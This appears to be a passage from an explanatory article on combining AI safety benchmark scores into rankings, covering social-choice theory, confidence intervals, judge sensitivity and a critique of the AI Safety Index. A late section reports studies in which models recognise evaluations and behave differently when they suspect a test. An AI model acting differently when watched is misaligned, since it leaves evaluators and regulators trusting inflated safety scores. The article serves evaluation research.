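| Pattern | All settings | Only accuracy measures | Time or length included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
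| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Nearly unanimous | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The high figures for accuracy are unsurprising because the four versions are nearly duplicates, differing only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate in an answer. The overall figure for single-peakedness fell from 40.9% to 30.3% when the researchers broke ties at random instead of alphabetically.

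Majority rankings can be consistent without any of these patterns, so the researchers checked for consistency directly. With three measures, the results for individual subjects were:

| Measures | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

In the second row, two near-duplicate measures can outvote the third, so the result is mostly a ranking by accuracy. The 80.8% in the last row is close to chance, since random rankings would be consistent about 82% of the time for sets of the same sizes. Short lists of models rarely produce cycles. Of the 83 sets, 35 contained only three models, and three random rankings of three models are consistent 94% of the time. Single-peakedness was less common than chance would produce, at 39.8% against 46.1%.

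Majority rankings were consistent much less often when the list of models was longer. The largest set had nine models, fewer than most public leaderboards have, and the published figures imply that at most about one in six of its majority rankings was consistent when only one of the three measures was accuracy.

These data all cover capability and efficiency, and no published study appears to have run the same test on safety benchmarks. Benchmarks for separate hazards probably resemble the last row more than the first, because they overlap much less than four versions of accuracy do. Someone setting up a safety leaderboard should therefore expect cycles unless there is evidence of a pattern.

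Even a consistent ranking can depend on trivial differences. In the questions about human aging, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The rankings were single-peaked, and the version with the shortest answers beat each of the others by 2 to 1. But one of the two votes it needed against the more accurate version was for answer length, where it averaged 1.00 bytes and the other version averaged 1.03.

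### From a cycle to a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure for cases like these:

1. Rank the models on each measure and check whether the rankings fit one of the three patterns. If they do, report the majority ranking.
2. If they don't, compare every pair of models. If there is no cycle, report the majority ranking anyway.
3. If there is a cycle, check whether one model still beats all the others.
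4. If none does, find the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. Report this shortlist along with the conflicting results inside it, and choose from it according to what the application needs.

The first step adds little once the table of scores is complete, because the second step will find any consistent ranking. The patterns are more useful to someone who must choose a rule before seeing the scores.

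The later steps often help. The researchers compared seven machine-learning programs on accuracy and two measures of speed, using 80 data sets from OpenML, a collection for testing such programs. Only four of the data sets fitted a pattern, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one program beat all the others despite a cycle among the others. All but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven programs.

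A shortlist can contain a model that nobody should choose:

| Benchmark | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P, Q, R, T |
| Privacy | T, P, Q, R |
| Weapons help | R, T, P, Q |

P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats T and T beats P, so all four models are on the shortlist. Yet P is safer than Q on every benchmark. Before publishing the list, an evaluator should remove any model that, like Q, is less safe than another model on every benchmark.

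Many buyers need only one model and don't care about the rest of the ranking. A winner is also somewhat more stable than a full ranking. When the researchers resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, while the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. But asking only for the best model doesn't avoid Arrow's problem in general. Okasha (2011) explains in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that similar impossibility results return if the choices from different sets of options must meet reasonable consistency conditions.

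### Using the size of the differences

Using scores instead of rankings avoids Arrow's problem only if, as Sen showed, the scores are comparable across benchmarks.

Suppose each benchmark has its own arbitrary units. A sensible rule should then give the same ranking if someone changes the units of one benchmark. But changing the units can turn a 2-point lead into a 20-point lead. If the rule also compares two models using only their own scores, it has to treat those leads alike. It can then use only which model is ahead on each benchmark, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

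A third model could provide a reference for measuring the gap between two others. If P's lead over Q is twice Q's lead over R, that ratio is the same in any units. Min–max scaling uses such ratios, which is why adding a model can reverse its results.

The alternative is for people to decide what a score on one benchmark is worth on another. Different kinds of comparison permit different rules:

| What evaluators can compare across benchmarks | A rule this permits |
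|---|---|
| Differences, such as one point on weapons against two on privacy | weighted average |
| Levels, such as whether 40 on weapons is worse than 87 on privacy | minimum |
| Percentage changes, if no score is negative | geometric mean |

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about choosing between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many reasonable ways to balance these criteria. Okasha pointed out that if we treat the criteria as voters, Arrow's theorem suggests that there is no acceptable way to balance them.

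Okasha argued that Sen's solution works in some cases. Bayesian statisticians, for example, multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory were true. Both numbers are probabilities, so neither has arbitrary units. The solution is harder to apply to fruitfulness, because scientists may be able to judge only which of two theories is more fruitful. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha agreed with a critic, Jacob Stegenga, that the solution is not available in every case.

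Okasha also warns that a comparison can be meaningful in the technical sense and still have no purpose. This applies to safe scores. They are all percentages, so a 90 on privacy is a higher number than an 85 on weapons, but that doesn't mean a privacy failure is as bad as giving useful help with a weapon.

Okasha notes that settling on an exchange rate brings back Kuhn's problem, because many rules then meet Arrow's conditions. If the scores are fully comparable, both the weighted average and the minimum can be used, and they produced different winners among the invented models.

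Another philosopher, Michael Morreau, objected that the criteria for judging theories can't produce every possible set of rankings, much as Susan Hurley had argued about moral criteria. For instance, which of two theories is simpler doesn't depend on the evidence. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) gives an example with seven theories and two criteria. Arrow's condition would require a rule to handle about 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 could occur in this example.

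Okasha accepted the point but replied that ruling out some combinations isn't always enough, since a much smaller collection can still lead to an impossibility. Morreau had himself proved a related theorem about rules that treat all options alike, ordering any two only by which criteria favor each. If the options are varied enough that every possible pattern among three of them occurs somewhere, no such rule can both respect unanimity and avoid a dictator. A leaderboard with hundreds of models and only a few benchmarks could come close to meeting this condition, even if no more models are added.

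### Leaving some models unranked

People who can't agree on an exchange rate between benchmarks may still agree on a range for it. Suppose they agree only that one point on weapons is worth between one and four points on any other benchmark. Among the invented models, C has a higher weighted average than A or B at every rate in that range. A and B switch order at a rate of about 1.1, so the evaluator can report that C comes first without ranking A against B.

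Even without an exchange rate between benchmarks, the evaluator can list the models that no other model beats on every benchmark. People who disagree about how to weight the benchmarks can still agree to reject the rest. Adding a new model may remove others from this list, but it can't change whether one existing model beats another on every benchmark.

However, the list can be very long. It includes all three invented models. If 18 models took eight benchmarks with unrelated rankings, about 17 models would typically remain on the list, compared with about seven with only three benchmarks. Real benchmarks are partly correlated, which shortens the list, but each additional hazard tested tends to lengthen it.

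*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses a more elaborate partial ranking to compare machine-learning programs on three quality measures across 16 data sets. The method ranks only some pairs of programs, and a statistical test then checks which of those rankings are significant.

An evaluator might allow ties that don't fit together, as when P ties with R and R ties with Q but P beats Q, in the hope of ranking more models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, this permits only rules that give each benchmark in some group a veto. One model beats another if every benchmark in the group ranks it higher, and never beats a model that any benchmark in the group ranks above it.

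Listing every model that no other model beats on all benchmarks gives each benchmark a veto over ranking one model above another. If only one benchmark has a veto, it becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense. An evaluator who wants a shorter list therefore has to make a value judgment about which hazards deserve a veto.

### Comparing each model with a fixed standard

Under a fixed standard, whether a model passes depends only on its own scores. If the standard is at least 80 on every benchmark, only Model B passes, and adding another model doesn't change the existing results. The ranking also can't contain cycles, because every model that passes ranks above every model that fails.

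Grades extend this idea to more than two levels. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion, from "poor" to "excellent," instead of ranking the theories. He adapts a result by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki to show that infinitely many rules for combining these grades meet a set of conditions much like Arrow's, including that adding or removing a third theory can't change the order of two others. One such rule ranks theories by their median grade, with a suitable way of breaking ties.

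Grades help only if they mean the same thing on every benchmark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. A "good" on weapons and a "good" on privacy must therefore represent similarly acceptable risks. Evaluators still have to compare hazards when they set the boundaries between grades. A pass mark makes this easier because they set only one boundary on each benchmark.

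Even with a fixed standard, the overall grade can fail to reflect a serious weakness, depending on the rule that combines the grades. Suppose 95 or more is excellent, 90 to 94 is good, 80 to 89 is fair, and anything lower is poor. If the overall grade is the median, taken as the lower of the two middle grades, Model A is good overall. It would get the same overall grade if its weapons score were 94 instead of 40. Boyer-Kassem points out that the result of his preferred rule does not depend on which criterion received which grade, a limitation it shares with performance profiles.

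The order of the calculations can matter as well. Here is one of his examples, with judges in place of scientists and benchmarks in place of criteria:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | good | good | fair | good |
| Privacy | good | fair | fair | fair |
| Prompt injection | fair | good | fair | fair |
| Median | good | good | fair | |

The model's overall grade is good if we take the median of the bottom row, but only fair if we take the median of the last column. An evaluator with several judges should decide the order in which to take the medians before seeing the grades.

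A fixed standard also leaves many models tied, which is fine for a regulator but less useful to a buyer who has to choose among a dozen that pass. The standard also can't depend on how other models score. If a regulator requires every model to score within five points of the best one available, a competitor's new release can turn a pass into a fail.

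## Testing whether the result would reverse

Raising the gate on weapons help from 75 to 80 changes the winner from Model C to Model B. The result could also change by chance, because Model C might have scored 81 instead of 78 on a different set of items. An evaluator can check for both kinds of reversal before publishing a ranking. It makes sense to check for chance first, because if the difference is only noise, there is no need to look for a better rule.

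### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the weapons benchmark has 200 items and Model C responded safely to 156 of them. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The true value here is the score that Model C would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. A common approximation, with the score s as a fraction and n items, is:

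s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

This gives 78 plus or minus 5.7 points. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better near 0 and 100, runs from about 72 to 83, so the test can't distinguish Model C from a model whose true score is 80. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 1,650 items. The interval for Model B's score of 85 is about 79 to 89, so even Model B has not clearly passed the gate.

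The overlap between the intervals for Models B and C doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend calculating an interval for the difference instead. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the difference is 7 points plus or minus 7.6, which leaves the order in doubt. If the models tend to fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 5.4 and Model B is clearly ahead. This is a good reason to give every model the same items and keep the individual results.

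Running the same item again narrows the margin of error less than adding a new item does. For example, Fable 5.1's 90.3% refusal rate on malicious coding requests came from ten runs of each of 61 requests. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin of error would be 2.3 points. If the model always treated a given request the same way, there would be only 61 independent results and the margin would be 7.4 points. Fable 5.1 led the older Opus 5 by 6.7 points on this test, so someone comparing the two would need to know how much the results varied between runs of the same request.

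Detecting rare failures takes much larger tests. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result on 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, if a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

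### Intervals for combined scores and ranks

A combined score has no simple formula for its interval if the rule involves gates, medians or ranks. The stratified bootstrap works for almost any rule. It treats the items in each benchmark as a stand-in for the larger supply they came from:

1. From each benchmark, draw as many items as it contains, at random and with replacement. Some items will appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model.
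2. Recalculate every model's score on every benchmark from the drawn items.
3. Apply the aggregation rule, and record each model's combined score and rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of each model's combined scores, the same range for its ranks, and how often each model beat each other model.

"Stratified" means that the draws happen separately within each benchmark, so no benchmark gains or loses items.

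If all eight invented benchmarks had 200 items and the models' failures were unrelated, Model C would have the highest average in more than 99% of resamples, but Model A would beat Model B in only about 72%. With the gate of 80, Model C would pass in about 28% of resamples, and when it passed, it would usually take first place from Model B.

The bootstrap can't produce failures that didn't occur in the test. If a model has a perfect score on a benchmark, every resample is perfect too and the interval has zero width, so the 3/n rule is better. The bootstrap can also be unreliable with very small samples. Agarwal and colleagues checked it on game-playing programs and found that the intervals were reliable with ten training runs per game but too narrow with three.

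One small benchmark can produce most of the uncertainty in an average. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. One model was truly 2.5 points better on the smallest test and equal on the others. The interval for the difference in their averages ran from 5.9 points in its favor to 1.0 against, and almost all of that width came from the 200-item test. A Bayesian method, which combines the results with prior information, identified the better model. But the prior counted for as much as 4,000 items per test and already favored that model, so the example gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a less accurate prior.

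Rank intervals are often wider than leaderboard readers would expect. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, but the middle 80% of their ranks across resamples ran from first to sixth. Thirteen entries had intervals that shared at least one rank, and the researchers put them all in the same top tier.

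They used a version of the bootstrap that draws about 270 tasks instead of the benchmark's full 500, because the ordinary version can be unreliable when models are nearly tied. Smaller draws are noisier, so the rank intervals are probably a little too wide.

The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first when it has been lucky. Xu and colleagues estimated this "winner's curse" at 0.9 points for the two leaders. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction, they chose winners on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These benchmarks measure usefulness and ability, but the model with the best safety score among many similar models will look too safe for the same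 reason.

### Uncertainty about which benchmarks to use

Resampling items assumes that the eight benchmarks are exactly the ones that matter. Often they stand in for a larger set, since someone else testing the same hazards might have chosen different ones. To see how much this could matter, an evaluator can hold the scores fixed and resample the benchmarks, drawing eight at a time with replacement:

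| Result by plain average | Share of resamples, drawing items | Share of resamples, drawing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| C ahead of A | over 99% | 67% |
| C ahead of B | over 99% | 85% |
| A ahead of B | 72% | 67% |

Model C's lead over Model A looks certain in the first column but uncertain in the second, because it depends on the weapons benchmark. Without that benchmark, Model A would be ahead. More items would make the result in the first column more decisive but wouldn't affect the second. The second column is only a rough warning, since eight benchmarks are too few for precise figures and are not a random sample. An evaluator who cares about exactly these eight can ignore it.

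Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the same distinction in about 30,000 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks. They define reliability as V/(V + E), where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models and E is the variance due to everything else that can change their order. In simplified form:

E = S + B/k + I/N

Here k is the number of benchmarks and N is the total number of items. B reflects how much the models' relative performance varies across benchmarks, and I reflects how much it varies across items. S comes from the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, because some models work better with one scaffold than another.

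Increasing N shrinks only the last term. Within a single benchmark, an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues report that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Their benchmarks all measure how well agents complete tasks. Safety benchmarks probably disagree more with one another, which would make B larger and a variety of benchmarks more valuable.

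### Recalculating under every reasonable choice

None of these intervals accounts for the evaluator's own decisions, such as whether to rescale the scores. Longjohn and colleagues resampled results for 16 image-recognition models on 19 tasks, simulating the individual answers because they had only each task's accuracy. When the models were ranked by average accuracy, the top two each had a rank interval from first to second. After rescaling, the one with the lower original average had an interval of exactly first, and the other exactly second. A reader who saw the intervals for only one scale could not have told from them that the other scale gave a different answer.

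The remedy is to list the choices and try them all:

| Choice | Options to try |
|---|---|
| Judge | two or more judge models, each with several wordings of its instructions |
| Unclear answers | count as safe, count as unsafe, leave out |
| Normalization | none, fixed anchors, min–max |
| Weights | equal, and both ends of a plausible range |
| Rule | mean, geometric mean, one or more gates |
| Set of models | with and without the weakest or most similar ones |

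The evaluator should include only defensible options and list them before seeing any scores. The evaluator then recalculates the result under every combination and reports, for each pair of models, how often each one came out safer and which choice changed the result. Six choices with three options each give 729 combinations. Once each judge has graded the responses, a computer can work through them all in seconds, because no other choice requires grading the responses again.

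Here is a small version for Models A and B, with two options for normalization, two for the weight on weapons help, and two for whether to merge the harmful-requests and jailbreaks benchmarks:

| | Plain scores | Min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, eight benchmarks | A, 88.1 to 87.5 | A, 0.63 to 0.25 |
| Equal weights, two merged | B, 87.3 to 86.8 | A, 0.60 to 0.28 |
| Triple weight on weapons, eight benchmarks | B, 87.0 to 78.5 | A, 0.51 to 0.40 |
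| Triple weight on weapons, two merged | B, 86.8 to 76.4 | A, 0.47 to 0.44 |

Model A is safer in five of the eight combinations, but this doesn't mean it has a five-in-eight chance of being safer. Four of those five results depend on min–max scaling, which is hardly necessary for safe scores. Without that option, Model A is safer in one of the four remaining combinations. Adding several near-copies of one option would also change the count, so knowing which options favor Model A is more informative than knowing how many combinations do.

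Model C beats both of the others in all eight combinations, so the choice between B and C depends on whether to apply the gate of 80. People who disagree about these models can focus on that question. For a single choice such as a weight, reporting the value at which the order changes is even more useful, as in the earlier table of weapons weights.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Several studies have applied one part of this test to real models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them all under 12 versions of its instructions, which shared the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Versions that differed only in surface wording accounted for most of the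 variation.

The ranking changed much less than the rates. Kendall's correlation between the rankings from two versions averaged 0.89, where 1 means the same order. DeepSeek V3 was reliably the least safe, and most changes were among models in the middle, much as in the earlier study that crossed five sets of prompts with five judges. When Zhang divided the versions among three judge models, the correlation fell to 0.74.

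Zhang reports that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 was unstable in 83.6% of bootstrap resamples. This figure counts every resample in which any two of the 12 versions disagreed, so it makes the order sound less certain than it is. In the published rates, Sonnet 4.6 is safer under nine versions, GLM-5 is safer under two, and they tie under one. For Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 the instability figure is 67.9%, yet Kimi is safer under 11 of the 12. (Sonnet was also grading its own responses, which might have helped it.)

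The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points between versions, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Copyright makes up a quarter of the items, so that change alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points, and the six models' average rate moved by about 12 in all. An evaluator could report copyright separately and get a much steadier score for everything else. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the study can't show which version was most accurate.

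### Answers that are neither safe nor unsafe

Some benchmarks let the judge give half a point to a response that neither helps with a harmful request nor clearly refuses it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models with at most 4 billion parameters. On HarmBench, GPT-4o as judge put 55% of responses in this category, and Llama 3.1 405B put 47% there. Many of these responses were irrelevant or incoherent.

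The researchers recalculated the rankings with unclear responses worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point, and again with those responses excluded. Among the 16 models that both judges graded, the typical model's rank varied over a range of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, at most 6% of responses were unclear and ranks moved by about one place.

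A small example shows how this happens:

| | Safe | Unclear | Harmful | Score if unclear = 0 | Score if unclear = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50 | 60 |
| Second model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 90 |

The first model leads if an unclear response is worth less than 0.4 points, and the second leads if it is worth more. Evaluators don't have to test every value, only the lowest and highest. A model with more safe responses and fewer harmful ones than another stays ahead whatever an unclear response is worth, and also if evaluators leave unclear responses out.

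The right value depends on the purpose. A regulator measuring harm might count gibberish as safe because it does no harm, but a buyer who wants a model that recognizes danger should not. Shaik and colleagues found far fewer unclear labels in published results for larger models, so this problem mainly affects small ones.

### A corrected evaluator that reversed two robots' scores

An apparent disagreement between methods may come from a mistake in one of them. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) examines VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models that control robots. Its evaluator adds up a safety cost for events such as hitting an obstacle or knocking something over, so a lower total is supposed to mean a safer robot. The maintainers revised the evaluator in July 2026 and labeled the change a bug fix.

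Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models with both versions:

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it completed the task | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, older evaluator | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average cost, newer evaluator | 1.1 | 15.3 |

The older evaluator compared each object's position with the wrong starting position, and it recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of trials even when the robot never moved. It also penalized fallen objects only when the robot completed its task, so π0 looked less safe largely because it succeeded more often. Without that penalty, the two models' remaining penalties were about equal.

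The newer version reported no falls in 5,720 trials with a motionless robot. By the 3/n rule, its overall false alarm rate is below about 0.05%. But the trials covered eight groups of tasks, and the upper limit for the smallest group is about 2.9%.

Of 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have scores that fit a numerical pattern produced by the older code, though this doesn't prove that they came from it. Jiang does not regard the newer order as a valid safety ranking either, because the newer evaluator tends to give larger penalties when a robot fails its task. An evaluator who finds a reversal like this shouldn't average the two versions, because the faulty one isn't a defensible choice. A trial with a robot that does nothing was enough to reveal the fault.

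### When models face different mixes of tests

A reversal can also come from simple addition. Suppose testers gave two models 1,000 prompts each, some mild and some severe:

| | Safe on mild prompts | Safe on severe prompts | Safe on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Q | 765 of 900 (85%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 785 of 1,000 (78.5%) |

P is safer on both kinds of prompt, yet Q looks more than twice as safe overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because 90% of P's prompts were severe and 90% of Q's were mild, so the overall results mostly reflect P on severe prompts and Q on mild ones.

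The reversal can't happen if both models are tested on the same mix of mild and severe prompts. P leads by 5 points on mild prompts and 10 on severe ones, so any shared weighting leaves it ahead by between 5 and 10 points. With equal weights, P scores 60 and Q scores 52.5. Hardy and colleagues likewise note that a test's difficulty cancels out of a comparison only when the models share conditions and weights.

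*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the name for a related problem in reducing bias in language models. In the pooled results, training a model to be less biased about one group did not seem to harm others. When the researchers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, they found that bias had become worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. When the mix of tests stays the same, pooling can still hide a decline like this, but it can't make a model that is worse on every part look better overall.

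Missing results often cause unequal mixes. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) analyzes how averaging whatever each developer has published gives each model its own set of weights. If Model A's developer left out the weapons score, Model A's average would rise from 88.1 to 95.0, moving it from second place to first. Model A would also come first if the models were compared only on the seven benchmarks they share, or if the gap were filled with 81.5, the average of the other two models' weapons scores.

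It is more honest to calculate how high the missing score would have to be for Model A to come out ahead. Model A's other seven scores add up to 665 and Model C's eight add up to 728, so Model A has the higher average only if its weapons score is above 63. A reader can then judge whether that is likely, given that the developer chose not to publish the score.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can create unequal mixes even when nobody hides anything, because testers often adapt their attacks to the model. They may record many easy successes and stop if simple requests work on one model, but try harder attacks if those requests fail on another, so the second model's results come from a harder set. The pooled success rates then have the same fault as P's and Q's totals. Evaluators can avoid this by running one fixed set of attacks on every model, or by using the same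 adaptive attacker on every model with the same budget and stopping rule.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of success can affect a comparison. A published study had reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The published figures therefore don't show which method is better.

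### Errors that every test shares

Averaging many benchmarks reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. It does nothing about an error they all share. Suppose one judge grades every benchmark, and call the true attack success rate r. The rate the judge reports will be, on average:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches) × r + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − r)

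Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Using the same judge on ten more benchmarks could repeat that 14-point difference on all of them.

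Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, they are worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The formula used to estimate the number of independent judges also applies to benchmarks with correlated errors, although these were not safety questions.

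A model that recognizes tests could distort its results on every benchmark at once. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to identify tests, these results don't show that they think about whether they are being tested, or act on it, without prompting.

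Some evidence suggests that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. The hazards may have been more obvious in the episodes that aroused suspicion, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer. Experiments that alter a model's internal sense of being tested are better evidence of cause. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier experiments of this kind changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

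Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave more safely. In one *SayDo* episode, the model guessed that the test required it to pour a hazardous liquid, and it did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effects of altering awareness vary in size and direction between models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test. Searching their reasoning for suspicion of a test would miss this.

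If every model behaved five points more safely in tests than in real use, their order would stay the same but some would pass gates that they should fail. If the effect differed between models, the order could be wrong too. Suppose the difference is six points for Model B on weapons requests. Its score of 85 would be 79 in real use, below the gate of 80. Resampling the items or trying other weights and rules would not reveal this, because every calculation would start from the same inflated score. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model responds to real users.

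## Judging published safety ratings

Most people who use a safety rating can't resample its items or regrade its responses. They see a number or a letter, and perhaps a page about the method. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What did the raters test, in which version, and who graded it?
2. How did they put the results on one scale, and how much does each result count?
3. Which rule produced the rating, and can a good result make up for a bad one?
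4. Which results are missing, and how did the raters handle the gaps?
5. Would the order or the grade survive another reasonable choice?

If a publisher doesn't release enough to answer these questions, readers should ignore small differences between its ratings.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies, not models. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to June 3. Seven experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (0 for an F, 4.3 for an A+), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

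| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66, C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28, C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01, C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32, D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88, D- |
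| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87, D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65, F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47, F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33, F |

Safety benchmarks play a small part in these grades, supplying four of the nine indicators for current harms and none in the other domains. Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, but if they had weighted the nine indicators equally, benchmarks would account for about 7% of the overall score. The Index mostly rewards policies, research and openness, and one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reasonably calls the Index more useful for judging vendors' governance than for ranking products.

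Human reviewers can also consider harms that the tests don't cover. The Index's reviewers failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that its model Grok had generated sexual images of minors. None of the four benchmark collections in the Index would have revealed this.

The order of the top three companies is fairly robust to changes in how the domains are weighted. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. According to the report, OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, so only a very heavy weight on that domain could put OpenAI first. Fourth place depends more on the weights, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have better grades than Meta on current harms.

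Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud means almost nothing. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in the sixth, but it trails overall because of small differences in the underlying scores that the letters don't show. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.01. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

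The letter grades are less robust than the ranking. In the table, the institute seems to have rounded every score down, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B- and leave Mistral as the only company with an F. So the report's finding that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed depends on the rounding. OpenAI's 2.28 is also a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

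Averaging the domains also lets a high grade for openness offset a low grade for plans to control future AI systems. If each company instead received its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and everyone else an F.

### HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Index reprints results from four benchmark collections, which rank different models as safest. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6 Max leads on HELM Safety, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 leads on AIR-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads on the other two. The Index has no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four.

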